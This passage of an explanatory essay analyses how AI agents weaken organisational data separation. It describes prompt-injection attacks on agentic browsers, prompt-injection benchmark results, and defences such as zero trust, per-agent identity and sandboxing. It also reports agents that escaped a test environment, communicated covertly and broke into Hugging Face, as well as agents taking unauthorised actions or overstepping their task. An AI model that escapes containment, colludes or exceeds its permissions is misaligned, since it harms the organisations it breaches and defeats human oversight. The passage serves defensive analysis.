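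In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported a broader test of seven browsers with built-in or added agents in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They carried out a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The user visits the attacker's page, which displays part of another website in a frame, and asks the agent for a summary. The agent also reads the framed content, follows the planted text and types its summary into a form on the attacker's page. The form then submits itself.

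The attack works only if the other website allows pages to frame it and its login cookies work inside the frame. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers showed only that the agent's access would permit such an attack if a prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security at the time, partly because their agents could do less.

Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report on the grounds that it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, although the researchers describe their attack on Atlas as a full proof of concept.

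Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several of these browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The same applies to the heating-controls company's separate accounts. Their separation used to block a stranger. Now that an agent connects them, every attempt has some chance of success, so the separation only slows an attacker down, and how well it protects the company depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

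None of these cases has a known victim, but people do plant such text. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites reports by the security company Palo Alto Networks (March 2026) and Google (April 2026) of prompt injections found on the live web. Most of these attempts may fail, but successful thefts would be hard to spot because the logs would look legitimate.

### How often it works

Developers now measure this resistance and publish some of the results. The Fable 5.1 system card from September 2026 includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. In its 37 scenarios, attackers try to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models, so the benchmark depends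 on attacks carrying over from one model to another.

| Model | Success after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | Not given | Not given | 24% to 53% |

For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 percent when the agent controlled a computer through its screen, 0.3 percent in coding, and 0.0 percent when it used tools. The renewal agent works through connectors, so the tool-use result is the closest match, and it is encouraging. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, while other developers' models may have had theirs.

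The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, so a low score may mean only that a model resists those attacks. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8 percent.

Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer models. The models ran with and without probes, which inspect the text that a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

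| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed attacks and worst of these three against the trained attacker, so a company can't choose a safe model from a single score. Anthropic notes that the test favours the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the exact setup and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

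Successful attacks were also concentrated in certain scenarios. If every attempt against Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05 percent chance of success, 200 attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would break about 39 of them. The attacker broke only 18, some of them repeatedly. Companies will rarely know in advance whether their own setup resembles the scenarios that were broken or those that resisted every attempt.

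Screen control has been a particular weakness. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a coding test, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. The later coding results look worse, but they do not show that newer models are weaker, because Gray Swan's attacker and scenarios may have changed between the two tests.

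Results for browsers have improved more clearly. Anthropic earlier reported an attack success rate of 1.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. According to Anthropic's September card, however, attacks that testers developed against the older Opus 4.7 still work on more recent models if the additional safeguards are off.

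Comparing companies is harder because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish different tests, as VentureBeat found in a spring 2026 review of their safety documents. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Text from connectors arrives in the second way.

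Few of these tests isolate movement from one system to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) notes that existing attacks on browser agents mainly targeted single web pages and none explicitly tested for violations of the same-origin policy. Its benchmark therefore has a second model rewrite planted text until a browser agent carries data from one site to another.

Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95 percent of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. Fable 5.1 stopped about 99.9 percent of single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark. But if an attacker sent one email to 10,000 companies and each company's agent had a 0.1 percent chance of following its instructions, about ten agents would follow them on average. If the companies all used the same model in similar setups, the number could easily be zero for one wording and several hundred for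 another.

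## Effort, obscurity and incompatibility as barriers

An agent can weaken accidental containment even when nobody plants text for it to read. Four of the six barriers at the heating-controls company, such as odd formats and tedium, made access difficult but not impossible, and an agent reduces that difficulty. In 1989, the US Supreme Court considered whether this kind of difficulty gives people any privacy worth protecting.

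### Scattered records and a single file

The FBI keeps "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. By 1989 it had them on more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a journalists' group, asked for the records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures. The FBI released data on three of the four after they died, but refused to release a rap sheet on the fourth, Charles Medico, who was still alive.

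The journalists wanted only information that was already on the public record. Courts keep records of arrests and convictions, and anyone willing to travel could search for those records. An appeals court held that Medico's privacy interest in such information was minimal at best.

The Supreme Court disagreed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. The Court used the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for the protection that the difficulty of such a search had given Medico.

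Stevens took the money the government had spent collecting and indexing the records as evidence that the individual items were not otherwise freely available. If the summaries had been freely available, the journalists would have had no reason to request one under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to federal records. He also pointed out that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the events in them were public. He concluded that a compilation can affect privacy more than "the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

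Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but not with a rule covering every private citizen's rap sheet. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress convicted of tax fraud five years earlier. Obscurity would protect that candidate too, even though voters would have a good reason to want the record.

The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), a guide for federal agencies, extended the practical-obscurity standard to all similar questions under the Freedom of Information Act. But the decision concerned only what agencies must release, so a private person could still visit the courthouses and compile a file by hand. The Court could protect Medico because one agency held any compiled file and could refuse to release it.

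An agent may leave no such file to withhold, because it can gather scattered records when someone asks a question, write the answer and discard what it gathered. The people in charge of each source see only an ordinary request for a record that the user may read. Stevens's reasoning about the harm of compilations applies to agents, but his remedy is much harder to use against them.

### Finding and translating

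The salesman at the heating-controls company would need a weekend to work out his colleagues' commission. Here is how an agent might change that cost, with invented times:

| Task | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant records | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| Put them into one format | 5 hours | 2 minutes |
| Match names, dates and amounts | 8 hours | 1 minute |
| Total | 16 hours | 5 minutes |

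Suppose that 100 employees have the same access as the salesman. One is curious enough to spend 16 hours of a weekend looking, ten would spend an hour, and 60 would spend five minutes. A search that takes 16 hours therefore deters all but the most determined employee. If the same search takes five minutes, 60 employees would do it, although nobody's permissions have changed.

Finding data used to require some idea of where to look. A salary spreadsheet called "Q3 bits" could go unread for years in a folder open to everyone, because nobody had a reason to open it. A search box helps only if the searcher guesses a word in the file. An agent can try many wordings, open the results and recognise a list of salaries even if it doesn't contain the word "salary". Someone who only asks for help with a department's budget could get a colleague's pay in the answer.

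Translating between formats took more skill. Suppose the payroll clerk leaves a copy of the monthly payment file on an office drive. It has 300 lines and no headings, and one line reads 0412, 07, M, 218450. An agent working for employee 0412 could decode it like this:

1. The first number never repeats within the file, so it is probably a staff number.
2. The employee's own payslip shows monthly pay of £2,184.50. The last number on the employee's line is therefore monthly pay in pence.
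3. The agent writes a short program that applies the same reading to the other 299 lines.
4. The program also works on next month's file, so nobody has to repeat the work.

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, describe this ability more generally. An agent given two data layouts can infer which fields correspond and write code to convert one into the other. They expect this to make translation nearly free. Companies used to leave many systems unconnected because building and maintaining each connection cost more than it seemed worth. Cheap translation therefore removes a common reason for silos.

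An agent that can use a screen doesn't need a programming interface. Marro and Torr argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any interaction that a person can have with a computer. They cite WebArena, a test of everyday tasks on websites, where the best score rose from 8.87 percent in March 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 percent for people. Older automation scripts often failed when a website changed its layout, but an agent can read the new page and adapt. The payroll computer is still out of reach while it has no network connection, because the agent cannot see its screen.

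Incompatible formats also kept mistakes from spreading. A wrong figure in the sales database could not reach payroll unless the clerk typed it in, and she might have noticed the error. Marro and Torr warn that agents can invent matches between fields or omit important ones, which corrupts data without any visible failure. An agent that read 218450 as pounds instead of pence could put the same error into all 300 payslips.

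### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

Combining facts can reveal something that no single record contains. Suppose the directors of the heating-controls company plan to close the engineers' workshop and have told nobody else. Three ordinary records contain clues. A support ticket contains a request for the IT staff to switch off the workshop's network in March. The staff directory shows that the engineers now report to a manager in another town. A revised expenses policy covers the cost of moving house.

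Each record has an innocent explanation. The company might be replacing the network, for example, or the manager might be covering for someone. Suppose that before seeing any of the records, an employee would put the chance of closure at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose each record is five times as likely to exist if the workshop is closing as if it is not, and that the records are otherwise unrelated. Each new record then multiplies the odds of closure by five.

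| Records combined | Odds of closure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | 56% |

Whoever set the permissions for the directory had no reason to hide it, because an employee who sees only the directory should put the chance of closure at 5 percent. The same is true of the other two records. But an employee who sees all three should think that closure is more likely than not.

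Ordinary access control cannot deal with this, because it checks whether a person may read a particular record, and no record states that the workshop will close. A manager also cannot review every combination in advance, because a thousand records make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

*The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (CIO.com, May 2026), which called human hesitation an "accidental safety property", also reports a real case of this kind. Its author, a practitioner, ran a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) against a company's internal IT-support agent. The agent could read support tickets, policy and procedure documents, and the staff directory. It could draft replies but not send them.

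The exercise began with a routine request for access. Within two hours, the agent followed a chain of records and reconstructed an ongoing reorganisation that nobody involved in the process had clearance to discuss. The author found no misconfigured permission and no action outside company policy, and the logs recorded every step.

People who work in intelligence and privacy call this the mosaic effect. An analyst handling the ticket could have opened the same documents, but would have had little reason to compare them.

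This account of one exercise comes from a single practitioner, who did not name the company or the model, list the clues or publish the log. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the testers steered the agent or how certain its conclusion was. A confident guess that happened to be right would be less worrying than a reliable method. One exercise also doesn't show how often agents reveal secrets during normal work.

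The author explains the scarcity of better evidence by citing a December 2025 paper. It reportedly found that more than 90 percent of privacy research covers only single-step leaks, and that no existing framework for evaluating agents covers inferences across several tools. An agent could therefore pass the usual privacy tests and still infer the workshop's closure.

### Thousands of failures

Effort also limits intruders, who give up when an attack takes too long. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents ran on OpenAI models and had escaped the environment where they were supposed to take a cybersecurity test.

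Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that carried out the whole intrusion. Over a weekend it moved into several internal server clusters. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models.

The company's later reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions. Most of them failed, according to The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026), but the agents abandoned dead ends, returned to earlier leads and eventually found a route through several independent systems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* dates the campaign to 9–13 July. A person taking one action a minute, eight hours a day, would need about seven working weeks to take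 that many.

The work was also spread among many agents. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, cited by The Hacker News, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Persistence can greatly raise an intruder's chance of getting through. Suppose a route has five obstacles, and each attempt on the current obstacle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The intruder keeps any progress, so a failed attempt wastes only the time it took. The whole route takes 5,000 attempts on average. An intruder who gives up after 500 attempts has about a 0.02 percent chance of finishing, while one who is willing to make 17,600 is almost certain to finish.

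The five obstacles protect much less than they seem to, because an intruder who keeps each gain can overcome them one at a time. A second obstacle then only doubles the expected work, so an organisation with five inconvenient silos may have only five times the protection of one. If every failure instead sent the intruder back to the beginning, the intruder would need five successes in a row, and the chance of that is one in a million billion.

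Defenders can set an intruder back by noticing an attempt and cutting off what the intruder has gained, but this works only if it undoes real progress. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that some of the agents' temporary environments disappeared during the Hugging Face campaign, and the agents rebuilt their tools in the next one.

Thousands of failed attempts should make an intruder easier to notice, but they also give defenders more to search. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's description of the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion and then to analyse the log, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. AI therefore reduces the effort of defence too, provided that defenders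 have the right tools ready before the attack.

Persistence is less useful against a barrier that blocks access outright, like the segmented network in the *Synthetic APTs* tests. The agents at Hugging Face got through because the systems had weaknesses. The Hacker News suggests that a capable human team could in theory have exploited many of them too, given unlimited time and resources. Few human teams have either, and that shortage had helped protect the systems.

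### Whether the barriers should fall

Some of these barriers benefit companies more than their users. Marro and Torr object to "walled gardens", platforms that make it hard for users to take their data elsewhere. A social network keeps members partly because their contacts and messages are there, and it has little reason to help them leave. Agents could make leaving easier, because they can copy a user's data through the screen the user sees, even if the platform offers no official interface. People could then switch services or use several at once, and new companies could compete with established ones.

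The same ability would let organisations with old systems and little money, such as a charity or a small local authority, connect two programs without paying for months of engineering. Existing laws already support some connections between systems. European data-protection law gives people a right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable format, and the EU's Digital Markets Act requires large messaging services to work with smaller ones. Marro and Torr think such rules help but arrive slowly and cover too little.

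Marro and Torr acknowledge that the security risks are serious, including malicious web pages that trick agents into revealing credentials. But they reject restricting agents to narrow tasks that a person has approved, because this would remove much of the benefit. They would rather give each agent a signed list of what it may do, have software check every action against the list, and stop or reverse actions that break the rules.

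The checking software is the weak point of this plan. Researchers say they still have to make it fast enough not to delay the agent and accurate enough not to keep interrupting the user. It would also have to recognise harmful combinations of permitted actions, because a list of permitted actions would not have stopped the IT-support agent in the CIO.com exercise. Marro and Torr expect that engineering and better governance can solve such problems. They may be right, but companies are already connecting agents without waiting for solutions.

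Marro and Torr's prediction that agents will make openness unavoidable also seems too strong. Platforms can deliberately make access difficult again. Cloudflare, for example, sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of useless content. And if most people reach every service through one company's agent, that company may gain the power to lock them in, a risk Marro and Torr also raise.

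Whittaker, Signal's president, discusses an app whose separation from other apps protects its users. Phones generally run each app in its own compartment, so a game cannot read the messages in Signal. This isolation was designed as a barrier, unlike the layout of an old payroll file. Signal also encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. But an agent that can see the whole screen can read messages after the phone has decrypted them, so neither protection keeps them from the agent or from anyone who gains control of it.

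Whittaker therefore wants developers to be able to exclude agents from their apps. This conflicts with Marro and Torr's proposal, because a dominant social network could use the same power to keep its members from leaving. A network that wanted to block competition could also say, perhaps sincerely, that it was protecting privacy.

Which argument is stronger depends on whose data the agent would expose. When a user wants to move her own photographs from one service to another, the platform's barrier mostly protects the platform, and Marro and Torr have the better case. A private conversation also belongs to the other person in it. If the user lets an agent read her messages, that person loses the app's protection without agreeing to it and may never find out, so Whittaker's case is stronger. A rule that let users export their own data but allowed messaging apps to keep agents out of conversations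 would partly satisfy both sides, although many kinds of data, such as contact lists and shared photographs, belong both to the user and to other people.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Signal's appeal rests on privacy, while Microsoft, which sells agents, helped to fund Marro and Torr's work.

### Were the permissions already too broad?

Another objection is that agents get the blame for other people's carelessness. Cosgrove (2026) makes this argument in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. On this view, if an agent shows an employee the salary spreadsheet, the employee already had permission to open it, so the company should correct the permission, and then the agent can do no harm.

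Oversharing, or giving people access to more files than they need, is easy to cause and hard to notice. Someone might share a folder with the whole company to avoid listing 12 names, or copy a confidential file into that folder by mistake. SpecterOps found a more dangerous version, in which people had administrator rights that had gone unnoticed. Silos can make oversharing worse, as they did at the British Library, where people copied files by hand.

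Companies are now repeating the mistake with agents themselves. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' access, found that 51 percent of the external actions of certain workplace chatbots relied on passwords or keys written into their setup. It also found that 65 percent of those chatbots had never been used, The Hacker News reports. These figures measure unsafe and unused access, not how often an assistant has shown a confidential file to the wrong person. But an unused agent still holds its keys, and the company would lose nothing by removing it.

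The objection works less well for facts that come from several records. The cases in this section differ in whether better permissions would have helped:

| What someone learns | Where it comes from | Would correcting permissions prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's salary | One spreadsheet open to everyone | Yes |
| Colleagues' commission | Customer records and old shared mail folders | Probably, if someone closes the folders |
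| The closure of the workshop | A ticket, the directory and a policy | Only by hiding records that people need |
| The reorganisation in the CIO.com exercise | Tickets, documents and the directory | No, by the author's account |
| A person's criminal history | Public records in many places | No, because each record is properly public |

Cosgrove's defenders could reply that the IT-support agent did have too much access. Perhaps each permission was reasonable, but nobody should have given all three to the same agent. Least privilege could apply to the whole set of permissions as well as to each one.

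That is a fair reply, but it changes the original claim. An employee with the same three permissions might have been safe, because one person reads slowly and has other work to do. The agent became dangerous because it could read and compare far more in the time available. The risk therefore depends on both the permissions and what their holder can do with them. A company that gives an agent the same access a careful employee had for years may still increase its risk.

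Correcting overshared files is still a sensible first step, because it removes the easiest discoveries and rarely interferes with anyone's work. Harmful combinations of records are harder to prevent, since each record has a legitimate use. The company in the CIO.com exercise might have avoided one by giving its agent access to less of the directory. The agent needs a team's name to send it a ticket, but it probably doesn't need to know who has recently changed managers.

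## Dividing agents, accounts and networks

The heating-controls company could scrap its renewal agent and go back to copying figures by hand. If it keeps the agent, it can rebuild some separation in the network, in the agent's account and permissions, and in the place where the agent runs and keeps its notes. It can also split the agent into several smaller ones.

### A network that refuses by default

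Older company networks had a strong outer barrier and trusted most of what was inside it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) replaced that trust with a check on each request, on the assumption that an intruder has already got in. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, explains how a request works:

1. The sales manager asks to open the sales database. Her request goes to a gate in front of the database, known as a policy enforcement point.
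2. The gate sends details of the user, her device and the connection to a policy decision point, which applies the company's rules.
3. The decision point may also look up other facts, such as the state of the device or whether the user has done her training.
4. It records a decision, and the gate opens or stays shut.

The same manager might get less access late at night from an unknown device abroad, and the gate can check again while she works.

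Microsegmentation puts such gates around small parts of a network. A traditional network might keep all its servers in one segment, where any compromised office computer can try to connect to them. With microsegmentation, each server can communicate only with the machines its work requires. The heating-controls company could let the agent's machine contact the workshop server and block every other office computer. An intruder on the sales manager's PC would again have no direct route to the source code.

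Network rules don't stop an agent from misusing the connections they allow. If planted text leads the agent to email the price list to a stranger, the agent sends it from its usual machine over its usual connections, so no network rule blocks it.

Old equipment is also hard to separate from the rest of a network. Some products enforce the rules through software on each device, and CISA warns that this may not work on legacy machines, which could include the payroll computer. A separate network device can protect such a machine, but it may reveal less about who is making a request.

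CISA recommends moving one group of systems at a time. The IT staff list what the group depends on and write the rules. They can first run the rules in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them. The reports might reveal a monthly backup that everyone has forgotten. The new rules don't keep anyone out until the staff turn on blocking.

### An account for each agent

The renewal agent currently uses the sales manager's access, so the sales database may record its actions under her name. In August 2026 NIST called for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The six agencies that warned against broad access also want each agent to have its own keys and certificates, according to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

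With separate accounts, the IT staff can cut off one agent without locking out the manager or stopping other agents. Investigators can tell the manager's actions from the agent's, and a key stolen from one agent doesn't give access to another agent's systems. But separate accounts only identify which agent acted. Planted text can still misdirect an agent into taking harmful actions under its own account.

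Official guidance on the details is unfinished. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out NIST's initial ideas in February, and their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST followed it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. (It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper used "AI".)

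Companies that wrote to NIST in a separate consultation broadly wanted agents to have unique identities and narrow permissions, with very fast ways to withdraw them. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) also found a consensus that NIST's existing identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are a foundation but don't fully cover agents. Some of these companies, including Okta, sell identity products.

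### Whose rights count

Once an agent has its own account, the company has to decide whose permissions to check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe an agent that can write almost anywhere on company devices because it installs security patches. An insider without special permissions asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. If the company checks only the agent's permissions, anyone who can give the agent instructions can use them.

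Checking only the user's rights is also flawed, because it lets the agent do everything the manager can do, including actions unrelated to renewals.

A safer rule allows an action only if the user may take it, the agent may take it, and the task needs it. In set notation, the allowed actions are U ∩ A ∩ T. Here is how the rule might work for one renewal:

| Action | Manager may | Agent may | Task needs it | Result |
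|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read another customer's contract | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Delete a customer's record | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Read the engineers' fault list | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Email the price list to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

The drawback of the fourth row is that the agent can't check whether the engineers have fixed the customer's fault until someone gives the manager permission to read the list.

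The setup in the last row would have stopped the stranger's email that tricked the agent earlier, but only if the software set the customer's address before the agent read any messages. If the agent could take the address from the mailbox, the stranger could supply one. An attacker who has taken over the customer's real email account would still get through.

It is hard to write down exactly what a task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A payment limit would not prevent this, and an instruction such as "keep the invoices moving" does not make clear whether the agent may sign.

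Agents that serve several people complicate the rule. If both the manager and a trainee will read an agent's answer, the agent should use only records that both may see. Agents can also pass work to other agents, and each should pass on no more authority than it received. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists both situations among the cases that identity systems must handle.

### Keys that expire

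OpenAI describes a way to put task limits into access tokens. The manager's request creates a task token, tied to her and to the software running the agent. When the agent needs the sales database, its software exchanges the task token for a narrower, short-lived one for that database and the specific action. A separate service can hold any long-lived passwords and keys, keeping them out of the text that the model reads.

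Suppose the agent prepares 60 renewals a month and spends ten minutes on each. A permanent token would work all month, while tokens that expire with each task would work for a total of 600 minutes, or 1.4 percent of a 30-day month. If a thief copied one of these temporary tokens from an old log, it would probably have expired already.

Expiry gives little protection against someone who controls the agent while it works, or who can copy the data within minutes, as the thieves did at Cloudflare. An agent can also keep relying on approvals after the circumstances that justified them have changed. In another of the agencies' invented scenarios, a support agent checks its permissions only once, when it starts. An attacker then takes over its scheduling tool, and the agent keeps using the stored approvals for functions that should require a new check each time.

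Stopping an agent does not cancel its tokens. OpenAI points out that another service may still hold a valid token after the task ends, and cancelling a token doesn't halt work already under way. The company therefore needs to be able to stop the agent and cancel its tokens. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on keeping such tokens away from attackers.

### Isolated execution and separate memory

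Many agents run programs and open files as well as using connectors. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how an operating system runs programs for an untrusted user. The language model corresponds to the user, and the software around it to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to everything else. A kernel has to enforce its rules however badly the user behaves, and the paper argues that an agent's software should do the same.

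A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can use only certain files, settings and network addresses. It can keep an agent that runs a malicious program from reading passwords elsewhere on the computer, but it can't stop the agent from misusing the access it has been given. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking challenge that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. None of these agents had to escape the sandbox, because it gave them internet access.

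Operating systems also give each running program its own memory, which other programs normally can't read. Pirch and colleagues found nothing equivalent in the four agents they examined. Every tool's results go into the same working context. The agents also keep lasting notes in text files, so a planted instruction can affect work weeks later.

One proposal is to give each tool call only the data it needs, with defined channels for its inputs and outputs, and to give each user a separate session and workspace. This would make one employee's secrets less likely to appear in the agent's answers to another. But text can still pass through the permitted channels. If one part of the agent summarises a malicious email for another part, the summary may repeat the malicious instruction.

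### Splitting one agent into several

Suppose the company adds four more connectors, so that one agent reads and writes eight systems. Planted text can then take 8 × 7 = 56 routes from one system to another. If two agents have four connectors each, there are 4 × 3 = 12 routes through each agent, or 24 in total. With four agents and two connectors each, the total is 8, and with eight agents and one connector each, there are no routes. In general, if n systems are divided equally among agents with m connectors each, n × (m − 1) routes remain.

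These numbers hold only if the agents are really separate. The next table starts with two agents of four connectors each and adds something that they share:

| What the agents share | Possible routes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Notes that the first writes and the second reads | 40 |
| A memory that both read and write | 56 |
| Free messages in both directions | 56 |
| One account with rights in all eight systems | 56, for someone who steals its token |

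Notes from the first agent to the second connect each of the first agent's four systems to each of the second's four, which adds 4 × 4 = 16 routes. For example, an email might lead the first agent to note that an employee has new bank details. The next day, the second agent reads the note and changes the payroll record.

Sharing an account among agents mainly helps attackers who steal its token. Attackers who plant text for an agent to read are still limited to that agent's tools, unless these include a general-purpose one, such as a web browser or a command line, that can use the account anywhere.

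Text that has to mislead two agents in turn may fail more often than text that has to mislead only one. If each agent has an independent 1 percent chance of following the text, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. But agents that share a model also tend to share its weaknesses, so the chance could be close to 1 in 100. A coordinating agent that exchanges free-form messages with all the others also reopens every route between them that the division closed.

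The agents can cooperate more safely through a fixed form. The engineers' agent might send the sales agent only a fault number and a status of "fixed" or "not fixed". The form has no room for an instruction, although planted text could still make the engineers' agent choose the wrong status.

### Where to cut

The company should begin with the work its staff actually do. Suppose its agent handles 200 tasks a month:

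| Task | Systems it needs | Times a month |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a renewal | Email, sales database, contracts | 60 |
| Arrange a customer visit | Email, calendar, sales database | 55 |
| Sort a support request | Support form, fault list | 40 |
| Fix a reported fault | Fault list, source code | 25 |
| Tell a customer about a fix | Fault list, email | 15 |
| Calculate commission | Sales database, payroll | 5 |

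Email, the calendar, the sales database and the contracts belong together because 115 tasks each use three of them. The support form, the fault list and the source code also belong together because another 65 tasks use them together. Separating the two groups interrupts only the 15 messages about fixes.

Dividing the systems equally between two agents would put payroll, the remaining system, with the support form. Any stranger can write to that form, and no task needs both systems. Giving payroll a separate agent removes six routes without interrupting any more tasks. The company could also leave payroll without an agent and have the clerk enter the commission five times a month.

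Heat-ray followed a similar principle and accepted only cuts that let people keep doing their jobs. A company that doesn't know its tasks well could first watch them for a month, much as CISA's permissive mode reveals forgotten connections.

To compare how much staff time each arrangement takes, suppose that a person spends ten minutes handing over each task that passes between agents. Suppose also that one in ten of these tasks fails and takes an hour to redo by hand, and that each agent needs two hours of administration a month.

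| Arrangement | Routes | Tasks that cross | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Two agents, four systems each | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Three agents, with payroll alone | 18 | 20 | 11 |
| Four agents, two systems each | 8 | 155 | 49 |

The four-agent arrangement is the best available set of pairs, but it still interrupts more than three-quarters of the work, because most tasks need three systems. Going from three agents to four removes ten routes but adds 38 hours of work a month, whereas separating payroll removed six routes and added two hours. On these figures, the company should stop at three agents.

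Some routes can also do more harm than others. A route from the support form to payroll is worse than one from the calendar to the contracts, so the company should give it more weight in the comparison.

Too many hand-offs can defeat the purpose of separation. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. A frustrated salesman who connects an outside assistant to everything he can open would reopen many of the routes that separation had closed, and the IT staff might not know.

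Even the three-agent arrangement leaves a serious gap. The sales agent still reads strangers' emails, has access to private contracts and can send messages out, so it has every part of Willison's lethal trifecta. The manager could insist on approving each outgoing message, but OpenAI points out that approval doesn't undo the fact that the agent has read sensitive records, or stop them from leaking through another permitted channel.

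### OpenAI's guide and the operating-system comparison

OpenAI and Pirch et al. both want barriers outside the model that hold even when someone has manipulated it, so that a company doesn't rely on the model to restrict its own actions. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense", and Pirch et al. treat the model as completely untrusted.

They concentrate on different barriers. OpenAI focuses mostly on what surrounds the agent: its accounts, its permissions, the approvals it needs and who can shut it down. It suggests measuring an agent by the most serious thing it can complete before somebody or something else has to decide. For example, a coding agent might be free to propose a change to a program but unable to put it into use.

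Pirch and colleagues examine how text from different users and tools mixes inside the agent. OpenAI mentions this mixing only as one of eight kinds of failure to test for. A company could follow most of OpenAI's advice and still run an agent that tells one employee another's secrets. But perfectly isolating each user's and tool's text would not have stopped the invoice agent from signing a contract, because the agent would have used only tools it was supposed to have.

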